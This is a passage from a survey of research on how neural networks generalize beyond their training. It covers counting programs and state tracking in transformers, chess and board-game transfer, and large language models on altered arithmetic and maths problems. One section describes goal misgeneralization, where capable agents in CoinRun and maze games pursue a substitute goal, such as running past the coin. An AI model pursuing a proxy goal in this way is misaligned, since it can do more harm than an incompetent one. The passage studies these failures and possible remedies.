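With a third count, the program can recognize aⁿbⁿcⁿ, even though the Chomsky hierarchy puts that language a class higher. It can't recognize parity, which looks simpler, because it has no way to tell whether a count is odd or even. It could compare the count with 2, 4, 6 and so on, but a program of fixed length can't list every even number. Huang, Yang and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program can recognize parity.

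Counting programs also cannot solve a task called flip-flop, in which some symbols write a value, others do nothing, and the goal is to identify the last value written. A two-state machine can do this easily. A counting program can track how many times each value has been written, but it cannot determine which came last if any number of do-nothing symbols can follow.

Suppose a task has a C-RASP program, and a learner picks nearly the simplest transformer, by a particular measure of simplicity, that perfectly fits every string up to length n/2. If n is large enough, that transformer is guaranteed to be correct on every string up to length n. Ordinary training does not follow this procedure, so the researchers also trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150, using 17 regular languages and eight other tasks. The transformers generalized on the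 tasks with a known C-RASP program and struggled on the rest. Whether a task had a known program predicted success much better than the standard classes of regular languages did.

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact and efficient test for whether a regular language has a C-RASP program. The test can distinguish languages that look almost identical, such as strings built from the blocks ab and aabb and strings built from ab and bbaa. Transformers generalized much better on one of these two languages than on the other.

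A counting program can recognize the language built from the blocks ab and bbaa but not the one built from ab and aabb, because only the latter involves overwriting. With ab and aabb, the partial string a can continue with either letter, while aab can continue only with b. Adding baab to either string gives a result that can continue only with b, which erases the difference between them, just as a new value erases an old one in flip-flop. With ab and bbaa, the partial string b needs another b, while bba needs another a, so no continuation is valid for both and none can erase the difference.

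Yang and colleagues trained transformers on 125 regular languages, again on strings of at most 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. For languages in C-RASP, accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths. For the others, it typically collapsed soon after 50 symbols. The researchers chose each network's settings by its accuracy on the longest strings and plotted the best run, which makes the failures more convincing but overstates how reliably the networks succeed.

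The theory does not predict how long the training strings need to be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length for C-RASP in general, although exponential bounds exist for a restricted version. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account available but notes the puzzling fact that transformers often generalize after training on fairly short strings.

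### Tracking a running product

Parity is also the simplest case of a group word problem, which asks for the product of a sequence of group elements. In parity, the elements are 0 and 1 and the group operation is addition modulo 2, so the "product" is 1 when the number of 1s is odd. Researchers call such problems state tracking because each element updates a state, as each move in a shuffle changes the order of the cards.

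The groups form their own hierarchy. In a commutative group, the product of a sequence depends only on how many times each element appears. A solvable group, such as S₃ (the six ways of rearranging three objects), can be built in layers from commutative groups. S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, is not solvable.

This last step matters because of a theorem by Barrington, which Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) build on in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*. The theorem shows that the word problem of any finite non-solvable group is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class whose circuits can get deeper as the input grows. A transformer that answers without writing out any steps can solve only problems in TC⁰, whose circuits have a fixed depth. If the two classes differ, as most theorists believe, no transformer of fixed size can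 track S₅ at every length without writing out steps. This limit doesn't apply to solvable groups, since *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that an idealized transformer can handle all of them.

The group ladder therefore predicts what a transformer could represent, but it predicts poorly where a trained transformer stops generalizing. Transformers already fail on parity, which is on the lowest rung. Yang and colleagues note that basic C-RASP cannot handle any group with more than one element.

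*The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) reports an experiment that shows both limits. Fixed-depth transformers got at most 14.4 percent of S₅ strings entirely right at length 40, which was within their training range. On parity, addition modulo 5 and S₃, they got at most 0.3 percent of strings right beyond the training length. That score must require every running product to be correct, since guessing a single parity would succeed half the time. An LSTM stayed exact on those three tasks, but its score on S₅ fell from 99.9 percent at length 40 to 85.8 percent at length 1,000.

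The results fit the theory, but S₅ differs from the other groups in size as well as solvability. It has 120 elements, and the largest of the others has six. Three groups of 60 elements would allow a fairer comparison: addition modulo 60, which is commutative; the even permutations of four objects combined with addition modulo 5, which form a solvable but non-commutative group; and the even permutations of five objects, which form a non-solvable group.

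### Four kinds of variable update

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* controls for more of these differences. It extends the ladder from groups to monoids, whose elements need not have inverses, and describes each level as a way of updating variables in a computer program. The researchers generated sequences that mix swaps with overwrites, then replaced the updates to make the easier versions, so all four versions have the same number of variables and the same update positions. They trained networks with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 updates and tested them on up to 64,000. Gated DeltaNet is a recent recurrent architecture, shown here in its more flexible form.

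| Level | Typical update | Transformers | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | set x once | fail to generalize fully | generalizes fully |
| Aperiodic | replace x with 4 | fail to generalize fully | generalizes fully |
| Soluble | add 5 to x | fail to generalize fully | generalizes fully |
| General finite | swap x and y | do not fully learn the training lengths | generalizes to about 10 times the training length |

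The levels also differ in how many steps can affect the answer. An overwrite makes a variable's earlier values irrelevant, while every addition affects the final value. Changing a value could affect the answer at 8 percent of the steps in a typical aperiodic sequence, compared with 76 percent in a soluble sequence and 75 percent in a general one. A drop between the aperiodic and soluble levels could therefore come from having more steps to track. The soluble and general levels have nearly the same share of steps that matter, so Gated DeltaNet's greater trouble with swaps is better evidence that the algebra matters.

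Even so, some of the top-level problems, labelled general, have solvable groups and belong one level down. The sequences have 2, 4, 8 or 16 main variables, and swaps among four or fewer variables generate only solvable groups.

The transformers' results are also a problem for C-RASP, which includes every r-trivial language. Transformers with rotary position labels, a common type, kept working up to about ten times the training length, but those without position labels began to fail as soon as sequences exceeded that length. C-RASP's guarantee only applies once the training strings are long enough, so 256 updates may have been too few. Because nobody can calculate the required length in general, it's hard to say whether this result counts against the theory.

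Recurrent networks also have limits, which depend on how they update their state. Many recent ones, including Gated DeltaNet, multiply their state by a matrix that depends on the current symbol. Parity is easy if that matrix can reverse the sign of part of the state, since the network can then flip the sign at every 1. *M²RNN* (2026) describes a proof by Grazzi and colleagues that networks cannot solve parity if their matrices have only positive eigenvalues, which rules out such a flip.

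That proof assumes exact arithmetic. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* shows that the proof's conclusion can fail when numbers are rounded. With rounding to multiples of 1/25, one permitted matrix switches the state between (9, 8)/25 and (10, 7)/25 at each step, so the state records whether the number of steps is odd or even. The restricted form of Gated DeltaNet generalized on soluble tasks in the experiments, but the construction doesn't show that the trained models learned this method.

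The problem's format doesn't seem to explain why transformers fail. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) presented permutation problems as lines of code that occasionally print the variables. Transformers still failed, while recurrent networks with suitable linear updates succeeded. When only some of the actions were observable, however, linear recurrent networks could do worse than non-linear ones.

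### Does written-out reasoning move the boundary?

A model that writes out its steps in a scratchpad can store the current state in the text and read it back. Zhou and colleagues used this to make parity easier by having a transformer label each 1 in the input and write down whether the count so far was odd or even. After training on strings of a little over 35 symbols, most runs generalized to 50. On the task of finding the most common symbol, however, a scratchpad lowered accuracy, because producing it took a more complicated program than giving the answer directly.

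Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) prove in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that if a C-RASP program with basic position information can generate a problem's written steps from a fixed set of symbols, the problem must be in TC⁰. Such a program can solve parity by writing "even", "odd", "even" and so on until it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. The last word is the answer, and the procedure takes only counting and comparing. S₅ is not in TC⁰ if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, so written steps of this kind can move parity inside the boundary but not S₅. For problems outside TC⁰, the result rules out reliable generalization to arbitrarily greater lengths, though a model trained on 20 steps might still handle 40.

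Kraus and colleagues get past this limit by modifying the written steps in two ways. They give every memory location its own label, with as many labels as the problem needs, and they record changes instead of values. Finding the latest of a variable's recorded values is the flip-flop problem again, which counting cannot solve. But if the steps record two changes from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0, counting them shows that the value is now 1. Kraus and colleagues prove that with both modifications, transformers can learn to simulate any computer program in a way that generalizes to greater lengths, at least under idealized training.

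In one set of experiments, writing out steps was not enough for transformers trained from scratch to generalize on parity, logical formulas or permutations. Adding labels and logs of changes improved the results, and similar formats helped three existing language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

Huang, Wen and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient-based training can teach a one-layer transformer to track states by writing out each step, even for S₅. This is consistent with the limit for a fixed set of symbols because every step in their problems has its own variable name, much like the labels Kraus and colleagues add. How well the transformer generalizes to longer problems depends on how the group acts on the states. In their experiments, a transformer trained on a cyclic group of six elements generalized to much longer problems, while one trained on S₅ generalized only to a small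 multiple of the training length.

Under the theory, the network generalizes poorly on the S₅ task because many permutations can produce the same state change, not because S₅ is non-solvable. In the cyclic task, exactly one element moves any given state to any other. The S₅ task tracks one of five numbers, and 24 of the 120 permutations send 1 to 2. These alternatives make it harder for the network to focus on the relevant step. If the task instead tracked the order of all five numbers, exactly one permutation would lead from any order to any other, and the theory would predict much better generalization even though the group is the same.

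Further training can make up for the shortfall. Huang, Wen and colleagues had the transformer solve problems twice as long as those it had mastered, trained it on its own written solutions, and repeated the process. After several rounds, it performed as well on S₅ as on the cyclic task.

Another approach is to run the same layers repeatedly, which adds computation without writing out intermediate steps. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports that this improves generalization on parity, copying and addition. It was less successful on S₅ in *The Lagrangian Brain*, where a transformer that ran its layers once per symbol got 68.2 percent of strings right at length 40 and none at length 1,000.

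The strongest language models also struggle with long state-tracking problems. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6. All four did well when updates only set or overwrote values, but fell to chance on both additions and swaps between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Additions involve solvable groups and many of the swap problems involve non-solvable ones, so the failures do not correspond to whether the group is solvable. They correspond more closely to the number of steps that affect the answer, which is high in both tasks.

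## Do game-playing models cope when the rules or starting positions change?

Models trained on one version of a game usually still make legal moves when the pieces or the starting position change, but they often play much worse. Some agents stay skilful but pursue the wrong goal. A low score doesn't show which failure occurred, so researchers have to measure separately whether a model still follows the rules, plays well and pursues the right goal.

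### Chess positions missing from training

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish, the strongest chess engine. Stockfish searches possible continuations before it moves, whereas the transformer reads the current position as a line of text and picks one of 1,968 possible moves without searching. Nothing prevents it from picking an illegal move. The training data was about 525 million positions from Lichess, an online chess site, each labelled with Stockfish's preferred move.

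Before training, the researchers removed every position in which a player had more pieces of some type than usual, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions arise in ordinary chess when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece, but they made up only 0.43 percent of the data. With them removed, two structural assumptions held throughout training, and either can be relaxed without changing how the pieces move. The tests therefore extend the idea of rule extrapolation from formal languages to chess.

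The other tests depart further from the training data. Chess960 shuffles the starting position but always places the king between the rooks and puts the bishops on opposite colours. Another set of starting positions drops both constraints. The most extreme boards give White 3 to 15 knights and 2 to 4 rooks against a lone king. In the variant Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing every white piece, while White still wins by checkmate.

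| Boards | Legal moves (%) | Stockfish's first choice (%) | In Stockfish's top ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100 | 56.3 | 94.2 |
| Extra pieces | 97.2 | 30.5 | 43.1 |
| Same-coloured bishops | 97.6 | 30.6 | 50.5 |
| Chess960 starts | 96.5 | 22.7 | 88.8 |
| Starts without Chess960's constraints | 97.0 | 22.8 | 84.6 |
| Crowded with knights | 90.2 | 2.0 | 13.8 |
| Horde, during games | 96.0 | not measured | not measured |

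The share of the network's moves that were legal fell only from 100 percent in ordinary positions to 90.2 percent on boards crowded with knights, while agreement with Stockfish's first choice fell from 56.3 to 2.0 percent. The 90.2 percent is the best evidence that the network learned how pieces move. By a rough count, White has between 50 and 80 legal moves on these boards, so a random pick from the network's 1,968 outputs would be legal only about 3 percent of the time.

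The legality scores at starting positions are less impressive because the pawns are on their usual squares, so a program that always moved the d2 pawn to d4 would score 100 percent. The network made 34 illegal moves in 959 Chess960 positions. If these were knight moves from squares where a knight normally starts, that would suggest the network had memorised openings, but the published counts don't show which illegal moves it made because they cover only legal ones.

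The network also made few mistakes with pins, where moving a piece would expose its own king to attack. In 1,000 puzzles with the piece combinations missing from training, 342 positions contained a pin, and the network made only four illegal moves, all with pinned pieces. But small error rates add up over a game. At Horde's 96 percent rate of legal moves, a player has about a one in five chance of getting through 40 moves without an illegal one.

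*Chess-World-Model* (2026) proposes a test of a model's knowledge of the rules alone. The model receives only the list of moves played so far and has to work out the resulting position. The out-of-distribution games consist of random legal moves, which lack the patterns of human play. Playing skill doesn't matter because the model never chooses a move.

### When is a different move a worse one?

Agreement with Stockfish is a harsh measure when several moves are about equally good. The Stockfish version that Mészáros and colleagues used for scoring matched an older version's labels on only 63 of 100 ordinary positions, so the network's 56.3 percent is closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

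The problem is worse at starting positions, where many first moves are reasonable. At most 20 moves are legal, and neither the network nor Stockfish often pushes a pawn just one square, which leaves about 12. Counting any of Stockfish's top ten moves as a success is too lenient, because a random choice among those 12 would succeed about 83 percent of the time, only slightly less than the network's 88.8 percent.

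In the researchers' list of opening moves, the network pushed the pawn on c2 or d2 two squares in 72 percent of the Chess960 positions, while Stockfish did so in 28 percent. The network matched Stockfish's move 22.7 percent of the time. It would have matched about 12 percent of the time if it had chosen the same overall mix of moves without regard to how the pieces were arranged, and 15.6 percent if it had always pushed the d2 pawn two squares. This suggests that the network adapts to the arrangement, though not by much.

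Dropping Chess960's two constraints made almost no difference. The constraints mainly affect castling and how the bishops are used later, so they matter little on the first move. Of the 5,040 possible arrangements, 960 satisfy both constraints anyway.

The drop from 56.3 to about 30 percent on boards with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops probably overstates the harm. These positions come from late in the game, when one player may be so far ahead that many moves win, and the other may have few moves left, all of them losing. In 457 of the 1,000 boards with extra pieces, the side to move had fewer than ten legal moves. The top-ten score excludes such boards, so it is not directly comparable with the first-choice score.

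Puzzles give a fairer comparison because Lichess selects positions where only one move is good, apart from alternative checkmates. The network found the first move in 70.5 percent of ordinary puzzles and 67.7 percent of those with the missing piece combinations. It solved the whole sequence in 58.8 percent and 54.7 percent. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, these differences could be due to chance, so unfamiliar combinations of pieces alone may not reduce accuracy much.

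On the boards crowded with knights, however, the network's choices look almost random. It picked Stockfish's top move 2.0 percent of the time, one of the top three 3.7 percent, one of the top five 6.3 percent and one of the top ten 13.8 percent. Random choice among about 65 legal moves would give 1.5, 4.6, 7.7 and 15.4 percent. These moves weren't necessarily bad, because White is so far ahead that most of them probably still win. Playing the positions out would show whether the network can still force checkmate.

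### Results over whole games

The researchers also had the network play 100 games against Stockfish at each of its five weakest settings. For Horde, they used Fairy-Stockfish, an engine that supports chess variants. The network then played fast games against people and programs on Lichess.

| Variant | Tournament score | Lichess rating | Average opponent's rating | Games against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
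| Standard chess | 61% | 1550 | 1572 | 14% |
| Chess960 | 36% | 1571 | 2041 | 57% |
| Horde | 15% | 1178 | 1650 | 76% |

The network came third of six in standard chess, fifth in Chess960 and last in Horde. The researchers had full-strength Stockfish play the first ten moves for both sides, so poor first moves can't explain the drop in Chess960. The resulting unfamiliar positions must have hurt the network's later play.

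On Lichess, the network's ratings in standard chess and Chess960 were almost the same. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on memorised openings, so they lose some of their skill in Chess960 too. This is plausible, but the comparison is weak because few of the standard games were against people and the Chess960 opponents were much stronger on average. The standard Elo formula predicts a score of about 6 percent against opponents rated 470 points higher, but the network scored 30 percent, so its Chess960 rating may not reflect its strength well.

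In Horde, the network did slightly better as Black, the side whose goal is different, but this is not evidence that it adapted to the new goal. Black had a clear advantage in this tournament, winning about 61 percent of the games between engines. The paper reports 31 wins in 250 games as White and 76 in 250 as Black, but the 76 must be the total for both colours, because the paper's results table lists 205 losses as Black, which leaves at most 45 wins.

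The network's input also gave no direct indication that the goal had changed. It consisted only of the position, and nothing in the network's training linked a missing white king to a different way of winning. Capturing pawns is useful in ordinary chess, so an unchanged strategy could win some of these games.

### Moving trained networks between board games

*Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2021) tested transfer across a wider range of games. Each network trained for 20 hours by playing against itself. The networks guide a search program that considers only legal moves, so the experiments test skill and goals but not knowledge of the rules.

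The researchers moved each network to a related game without retraining and played it against a network trained on that game. A win rate of 50 percent means the two were equally strong. In Hex, players place stones to connect opposite sides of the board, and in Misère Hex, making that connection loses the game. Breakthrough is a race to the far side of the board, and Broken Line requires a diagonal line of a given length.

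| What changed | Game A | Game B | A-trained network playing B | B-trained network playing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board size | Hex, 9×9 | Hex, 13×13 | 100% | 0.7% |
| Length of winning line | Broken Line, 3 | Broken Line, 4 | 5.7% | 19.3% |
| Board shape | Breakthrough, size 8 square | Breakthrough, size 8 hexagonal | 1.0% | 0% |
| Winning condition reversed | Hex, 11×11 | Misère Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 0% |

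The perfect score on the larger Hex board is less remarkable than it seems because the network trained on 19×19 Hex was weak. Games on large boards take longer, so a network trained on them gets less practice in 20 hours. Even a network trained on a 7×7 board beat the 19×19 network 92 percent of the time on the larger board. The same problem may have inflated another result, a 97 percent win rate for a network that moved from Minishogi, played on a 5×5 board, to full Shogi, a Japanese relative of chess played on a 9×9 board.

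Misère Hex comes close to relaxing a single assumption, because the board, stones and legal moves stay the same but connecting your sides now loses the game instead of winning it. The zeros could mean that the networks pursued the old goal skilfully and so lost, or that they played badly. Comparing each transferred network with an untrained one would help to decide. If the transferred network lost more often, its skill was probably working against it.

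After another 20 hours of training on the new game, many transferred networks played as well as or better than networks trained only on that game. Some remained far behind, especially those transferred to Hex from Diagonal Hex, where only diagonal connections count. Earlier training can therefore do lasting harm. *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2023) later extended the method to any pair of games in a library of more than 1,000.

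Agents can also fail when a game becomes easier. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on simplified versions of the Atari games they had trained on. The agents' performance dropped sharply, but people's did not. Added difficulty can't explain the drop, which the researchers attribute to the agents' reliance on shortcuts.

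### The agent that ran past the coin

An older experiment separates skill from goals more clearly. It uses CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player's character starts at the far left of a level and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The only reward is for collecting the coin.

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the end, then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere. The agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. During training, getting the coin and reaching the end had always earned the same reward, so nothing had forced the agent to learn one goal rather than the other.

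Researchers now call the CoinRun failure goal misgeneralization, and distinguish it from a loss of capability, in which an agent dies, gets stuck or acts aimlessly. "Goal" here means a description that helps to predict the agent's behaviour, and doesn't imply that the agent represents the goal internally. The distinction matters for safety because a capable agent pursuing the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one, which mainly causes accidents.

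The number of coins collected can hide this failure. In a *CoinRun* replication, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that the standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a simple program that kept moving right, with random jumps. The program often succeeded because many coins were in its path. The researchers think the agent's small advantage could come from avoiding obstacles.

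The paper's method, ACE, raised the figure to 71.70 percent. It used images from the new levels to construct two possible goals, and a person could then choose the right one. The agent also practised on the new levels, so its score measures adaptation rather than transfer without retraining.

The original agent has an actor, which chooses its moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. In further tests, Koch and colleagues found that the two had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same rewards, so "go to the end of the level" overstates what the agent had learned. The critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor kept moving right and went through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate had peaked just before the wall.

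The structural assumption can also be about the ratio of objects rather than their position. In another game, an agent needed keys to open chests and received a reward for each chest it opened. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need before opening the last chest.

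### How many exceptions does training need?

Koch and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of levels. The more often the coin moved during training, the less often the agent later ran past it. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2 percent of levels cut these failures to roughly a third of their original rate. The agents also died or got stuck somewhat more often, so counting only the missed coins would overstate the improvement.

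The exceptions don't have to cover every position. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. It had never seen a coin in the first 80 percent during training, but the variation near the end was enough for it to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent may still learn a substitute goal when a few training levels separate it from the intended one. Suppose that total rewards range from 0 to 1 and that a fraction α of training levels separates the two goals. An agent that perfectly pursues the substitute gets the best possible reward on the other levels and falls short by at most 1 on each of these, so its average is at most α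 below the best possible, or 0.01 if α is 1 percent. If training can produce any agent whose average is within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, it can produce this one. Rare prompts cause the same problem in language models.

The researchers varied α from 0.001 to 10 percent in three maze games. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, so an agent could learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal until α reached about 10 percent in two of the games and about 1 percent in the third. The 2 percent that helped so much in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

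The proposed remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so those levels come up more often in training. In this game, every version of the method worked with α at 1 percent, where ordinary training failed. The most advanced version worked in all three games at every α tested above zero.

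That version relied on an exact calculation of the best possible reward, which is usually unavailable. When the method instead estimated this reward from the agent's own best results, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. The agent rarely did well by chance on the revealing levels, so the method underestimated how much reward the agent was missing.

### Can training history predict the wrong goal?

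Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve trained on a single object, and the other 96 trained on one object and then had a second round of training, usually with a different one. The researchers then gave each agent a choice between two objects in 276 new combinations. If each object A has a score s(A), their model of these choices is

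P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A))).

In 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs, scores fitted to some of the choices correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Training never required this consistency, because each training maze contained only one object. Preferences from the first round also tended to persist through the second, even for features that the second object lacked.

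Shape generally influenced these choices more than colour. Koch and colleagues had found the opposite. Their agent, trained to reach a yellow gem, almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem. They tested only one pair of objects, Brown and Young ran each training sequence only once, and both results may depend on the particular shapes and colours used.

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. The model has 57 fitted parameters shared across 298 agents, some of which had trained with distracting objects present. When the researchers fitted it only to agents with one round of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two rounds better than the alternatives they tried. A version that ignored order did nearly as well, so the set of objects an agent had trained on mattered more than the order of the rounds.

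## How do large language models do when familiar problems get altered rules?

Large language models from 2023 to 2025 usually kept some of their skill when researchers altered a familiar rule, but they made many more mistakes. Part of the drop in accuracy seems to come from strategies that only suit the usual rules. The rest comes from altered problems that are harder for anyone or, in a few cases, can't be solved with the information given.

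In the experiments on algebra, grammars and chess, researchers chose the training data, so they knew which test cases were new. GPT-4's training text could include almost anything ever published, and nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what it contains, so researchers have to argue that a test is new to the model. To support that argument, they can alter a rule that nearly all published examples share, or generate problems more complicated than any they expect to find in print. For more control, they can train a model from scratch or fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on examples they have chosen.

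### Addition in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 tasks and changed the conditions of each. They call the results counterfactual tasks. If f_w(x) is the correct answer to question x under conditions w, they change w but keep the general procedure for finding the answer. Four of the tasks show how this works:

| Task | Usual condition | Altered condition | Control question |
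|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | base 10 | base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | Which number comes next? |
| Running code | lists count from 0 | lists count from 1 | What does a very simple program print? |
| Chess openings | usual starting position | knights and bishops swapped | Where do the knights and bishops start? |
| The card game SET | the number of symbols is the same on all three cards, or different on all three | the number must be neither | Is this set valid? |

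Base 9 has no digit 9, so 10 comes straight after 8. The sum 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 but 63 in base 9. In the chess task, the model only has to judge whether a four-move opening is legal, so it doesn't need the playing skill that the chess transformer needed.

The control questions check whether a model has understood the altered rule. A model that overlooked the words "base 9" would get many sums wrong, but that wouldn't show it couldn't add in base 9. If it answers that 20 comes after 18, it has at least understood what base 9 means.

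Wu and colleagues tested early-2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. GPT-4 usually passed the control questions, but all four models did substantially worse on the altered tasks. Their results were still mostly better than chance. The Decoder's *Language models like GPT-4 memorize more than they reason, study finds* reports that GPT-4's accuracy on addition was over 95 percent in base 10 and under 20 percent in base 9.

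About 24 percent of two-digit sums have the same written answer in base 9 and base 10, because neither column adds up to 9 or more. If the questions were a random sample of two-digit sums, GPT-4 would have scored higher in base 9 by ignoring the new rule and adding as usual. Unless the researchers left out sums with matching answers, some of its errors must have come from mixing the two procedures. Putting up to 16 worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap between base 10 and the other bases but didn't close it.

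### Unfamiliar rules or harder problems?

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models' skill rested partly on procedures tied to the usual conditions. Their best evidence is that common alterations lowered accuracy less than rare ones. The models did better at arithmetic in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10. On guitar chords in altered tunings, GPT-4 did best with drop-D, a popular tuning. Among the less common tunings, its accuracy generally fell with distance from standard tuning.

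As the numbers being added grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases. The researchers see this as a sign of memorization, since a memorized answer is no harder to recall when the sum is long. But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, probably too many for most of the sums to have appeared in the training text, so a well-practised procedure for base 10 seems a likelier explanation.

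Another interpretation is that the models have a general ability that works less well under unfamiliar rules. In most tasks, the models that did best under the usual conditions also did best under the altered ones, which would be surprising if the usual scores came from memory alone. Wu and colleagues accept this and place reasoning and reciting on a continuum.

Some of the altered tasks are also harder in themselves. Base 11 needs an extra digit. A musician asked for the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key may recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. In SET, any two cards normally determine the third, but under the altered rule either of two cards would usually complete the set. People may also do worse with unfamiliar rules when short of time, though Wu and colleagues expect them to cope given enough time.

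Other alterations may be too easy to undo. The researchers made the premises of a logic puzzle false by replacing words, so that a statement about dogs became one about headphones. A model could change the word back and solve a puzzle it already knew. The drop in accuracy could therefore be larger or smaller than the models' real dependence on familiar conditions.

A later paper, *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite maths problems around a changed rule, then tested fine-tuned models on them. In the published examples, the models ignore the explicit new rule and apply the familiar one. These examples were chosen to illustrate failures, so they are little evidence of how often this happens.

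High scores on familiar tasks can come from narrow skills. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) introduces KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter model that can only solve chess puzzles. On a large set of beginner puzzles, it beat recent open-source language models that had been trained on chess. This shows that pattern matching is enough to do well on such puzzles, but it doesn't show that the larger models solved them that way.

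### Word problems of any depth

Researchers can also create new problems by making them more complicated than published ones. *MathGAP* (Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues, 2025) generates word problems about who has how many apples and controls the proof that leads to each answer. A proof's width is the number of facts it starts from, and its depth is the largest number of steps between a fact and the answer. A proof is linear if each step uses at most one earlier conclusion. In a nonlinear proof, some steps combine several earlier conclusions, so the solver has to keep track of one result while working out another.

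The researchers tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on 400 problems at each level of difficulty. Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, was almost perfect on linear problems up to depth 10. On nonlinear problems, every model's accuracy fell towards zero as the depth rose from 3 to 6. Two early reasoning models, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, did better on the nonlinear problems, but they solved only 5 and 11 percent of a harder set that the researchers built.

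The deeper nonlinear problems also contain more facts, 5 at depth 2 and 10 at depth 3. But the number of facts can't fully explain why they are harder, because linear problems with 10 facts were considerably easier than nonlinear ones with 10. The nonlinear problems also use an unusual kind of sentence, which equates the difference between two people's apple counts with the difference between two other people's. Opedal and colleagues found that models made errors both in using these sentences and in returning to earlier results.

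One of their tests comes much closer to relaxing a single assumption. They moved one sentence of a linear problem to the front without changing the facts or the answer. Every model did worse, often because it made a logical mistake at the step that needed the moved sentence. The models had evidently relied to some extent on facts appearing in the order the solution uses them.

### OMEGA's three kinds of new problem

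Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, take control of part of the training. They wrote 40 templates that generate maths problems, and paired training problems with test problems that differ in one of three ways:

| Kind of test | Training problem | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory (harder instances) | count the rectangles in an octagon | count the rectangles in a 12-sided polygon |
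| Compositional (combined skills) | find the greatest common divisor of two integers; find the real roots of a polynomial | find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| Transformative (a new kind of solution) | count the five-letter words that use at most three c's, two a's and two t's | count the n-letter words that use each of three letters at most n − 1 times |

The last row illustrates a new kind of solution. In the training problem, the solver can count the words with three, two and one c separately, which gives 40 + 60 + 30 = 130. In the test problem, counting all 3ⁿ words and subtracting the three that use only one letter is much quicker, and gives 3ⁿ − 3.

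Before any fine-tuning, the researchers tested four leading models of early 2025: DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini. Accuracy was near 100 percent on the easiest problems and fell towards zero on the hardest. On one type of counting problem, giving the models up to 32 tries helped at moderate difficulty but not at the highest level, even though solving one of those problems methodically takes only 36 intermediate results.

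DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning gives some idea of why. In about 38 percent of its wrong answers to the easiest problems, it had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. In its failed attempts to find the rank of a matrix, the share of its reasoning devoted to calculation fell from about 65 percent for the smallest matrices to below 40 percent for the largest, while the share devoted to guessing rose. These figures are approximate because another model, o4-mini, labelled the reasoning.

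### What carries over from fine-tuning?

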